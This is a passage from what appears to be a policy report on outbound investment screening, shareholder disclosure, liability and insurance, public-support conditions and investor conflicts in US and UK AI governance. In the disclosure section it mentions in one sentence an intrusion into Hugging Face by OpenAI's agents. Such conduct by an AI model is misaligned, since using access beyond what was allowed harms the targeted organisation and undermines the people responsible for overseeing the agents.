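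On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed to drop the limits for AI. K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban covered investments in any company from these countries that develops an AI system, whatever the system does. The law firm notes that Congress did not require this. The Treasury accepted comments until December 7 and must finish its rules by March 13, 2027. The current rule applies until the new ones take effect.

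The Treasury argued that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly over a similar complaint, whereas the Treasury's answer is a blanket ban.

Under the proposal, the California fund could not buy its 4%, and a violation could cost it up to $40 million, twice the value of the deal. The fund also couldn't invest in a Chinese company that sells robots running on someone else's model, which would close a gap in the existing rule. In 2025 the California firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent built on other companies' models. Semafor reported that Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rule didn't apply, partly for that reason, and that the Treasury later asked about the deal.

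A complete ban is easier to obey, but officials would no longer receive the notices that show which Chinese companies are attracting American money. It would also cover many harmless products. And the same government had approved chip sales to China that could help a developer far more than a small investment.

### How well the screening works

The Treasury's first penalty under its outbound investment program was for failing to report a very small deal. In April 2025, a Chinese fund owned by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, put about $92,478 into a Shanghai robotics company, and nobody notified the Treasury. Officials found the deal through their own monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000. Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests that the provision on controlling robots applied. The investment itself was apparently legal, according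 to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*.

Other notices may be missing too. The US Treasury Department estimated in 2024 that its outbound investment rule would affect 318 transactions a year, or about 556 in 21 months. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the department received roughly 100 notifications in that time. The estimate was deliberately high and included prohibited deals, and investors may have left China. But officials can't rule out that many investors failed to file.

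Finding them takes staff, and Congress authorized $150 million for the program in each of two years, more than three times CFIUS's 2025 budget of about $45 million, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). But the money must be appropriated separately, and Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says the Treasury itself requested less than $10 million and seven new employees.

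### Telling shareholders about the risks

Both kinds of screening are about who owns a company. Several proposals would instead give owners a reason to care about safety, starting with better information.

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. A listed company must disclose "material" information, meaning anything likely to matter to investors' decisions. Gertz and Kilcrease want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to explain when a model's possible misuse or loss of control is material, including when the company uses the model only internally. A developer that boasted about its safeguards while hiding their failures would risk bad publicity and lawsuits from the shareholders it misled.

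A rule in force since December 2023 provides a precedent. It requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it lets the attorney general delay disclosure for national security. But the rule covers only harm to the company's own systems and data. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both been listed in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to report the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, while OpenAI might not have.

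A more basic limit is that shareholder disclosure rules only require information that affects the value of the shares, and a danger to the public may not affect it. Some shareholders might even welcome news of a powerful cyber model because the model would sell well. Companies also tend to list every risk they can think of in their disclosures, so a serious warning is easy to miss. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore want developers to report the most severe risks confidentially to CAISI as well. Investors could then press a company to fix ordinary weaknesses, while details that might help an attacker would go only to the government.

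### Making investors pay for accidents

Investors lose at most what they put in. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year,

but its shareholders' expected loss is only

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million a year.

A $500 million safety measure that removed the danger would benefit society but leave shareholders worse off. Stricter liability alone can't fix this, because the company can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth.

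Liability could work well for smaller accidents, but nobody knows how courts will divide it among the developer, the company that builds a product on the model and the customer who uses it. Gertz and Kilcrease want Congress to settle this in advance, and they oppose a broad exemption like the one that protects social media companies from lawsuits over users' posts. They suggest that, if Congress does nothing, officials and companies agree on good safety practices, which judges could use to decide whether a developer was careless.

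Insurance would turn a rare, enormous loss into a yearly premium that investors notice. An insurer could charge less for a developer with secure sandboxes and good outside audits. But some large insurers have started to exclude AI from general policies because they can't estimate the risk, and few companies sell separate AI coverage. Gertz and Kilcrease think independent certification would help insurers set prices, but certifiers would need the same scarce skills as the auditors proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

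A law could make insurance compulsory, as Congress did for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large plant carries private insurance, and all reactor operators share the cost of an accident that exceeds that coverage. Together these provide about $16 billion. In return, the law limits what the industry has to pay. A similar pool for AI would give every developer a reason to watch its competitors' safety, but the pool would be small because there are so few frontier developers. A cap on liability would also leave the public paying for the worst accidents.

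### Conditions on public support

The government can also place conditions on assistance that companies want. Gertz and Kilcrease propose that foreign companies seeking American chips and data center technology accept standards for physical and computer security, check who their customers are, and allow audits. CAISI and other NIST experts would write the standards.

In a January 2025 executive order, Biden offered federal land for AI data centers to companies that agreed to security measures and to assess the national security risks of models they developed there. Trump revoked the order that July in favor of faster permits. Such conditions affect only companies that need government help, and a developer with enough money can build on private land.

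Government loans could also carry security terms. The Pentagon created the Office of Strategic Capital in 2022 to draw private investment into technologies the military needs. Its first direct loan, in 2025, was $150 million to the rare earth miner MP Materials. The office works mainly with industrial suppliers, so it has little influence over frontier developers. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark after criticism. David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. A guarantee would have given the government strong grounds to set security terms, but also a large financial interest in OpenAI's success.

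### The state as a shareholder

The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, but accepted no board seat. Officials would learn little from a similar stake in an AI developer unless they negotiated access to information. The stake would also give the government a financial interest in the company releasing models sooner, while another part of the government was deciding whether to delay them.

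A "golden share" would avoid some of this. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government got a veto over certain decisions without a claim on profits. In an AI company, a similar veto could cover selling control to foreigners or moving model weights abroad. But a president could use a loosely written veto to punish a company, so the terms would need to be narrow and public.

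Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to help British AI companies grow. Its chair, James Wise, is a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. The money could give officials an early view of promising start-ups, but it won't buy influence over frontier AI, because the largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $660 billion in 2026, roughly a thousand times as much.

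### Investors in public office

Governments have also brought in investors to work for them. Investors know which companies can raise money, what a delay costs and who is worth hiring. But they may own shares in the companies their decisions affect.

David Sacks, co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a part-time official from January 2025 to March 2026. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025, stating that he had sold or was selling many of his holdings. The New York Times used his filings to count 708 technology investments he still held that November, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. The filings did not give the value of those investments. Sacks denied any conflict, and his spokeswoman said government service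 had cost him money.

No public evidence shows that these holdings changed his advice. He had long opposed regulation, and people without AI investments made the same arguments. But he helped soften the June 2026 order on pre-release review, and the public can't judge how much he stood to gain from the change.

By then Sacks was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen's firm has stakes in OpenAI and xAI and helps fund campaigns against AI regulation. The council only advises the president, who benefits from hearing from people who build chips and models. But most of its members are executives or investors, so it is poorly placed to tell him when the industry is wrong. Members of such councils usually disclose their finances confidentially, if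 at all.

Scott Kupor, the former Andreessen Horowitz partner on the Super Intelligence Force, has more formal authority. His experience could help with the government's shortage of technical staff. In December 2025, as head of the federal personnel office, he announced a program to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Because he needed Senate confirmation, he had to file a public financial disclosure and an ethics agreement. Resigning from a venture firm does not by itself remove a conflict of interest, because a former partner can keep receiving profits from old funds for years.

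Britain handled this conflict of interest better when it chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who knew the field, to chair its AI taskforce in 2023. He agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies that built foundation models or worked on their safety, and to make no new investments in such companies while he was chair. This is only one case, but it suggests that a government can use an investor's expertise without letting him keep the investments.
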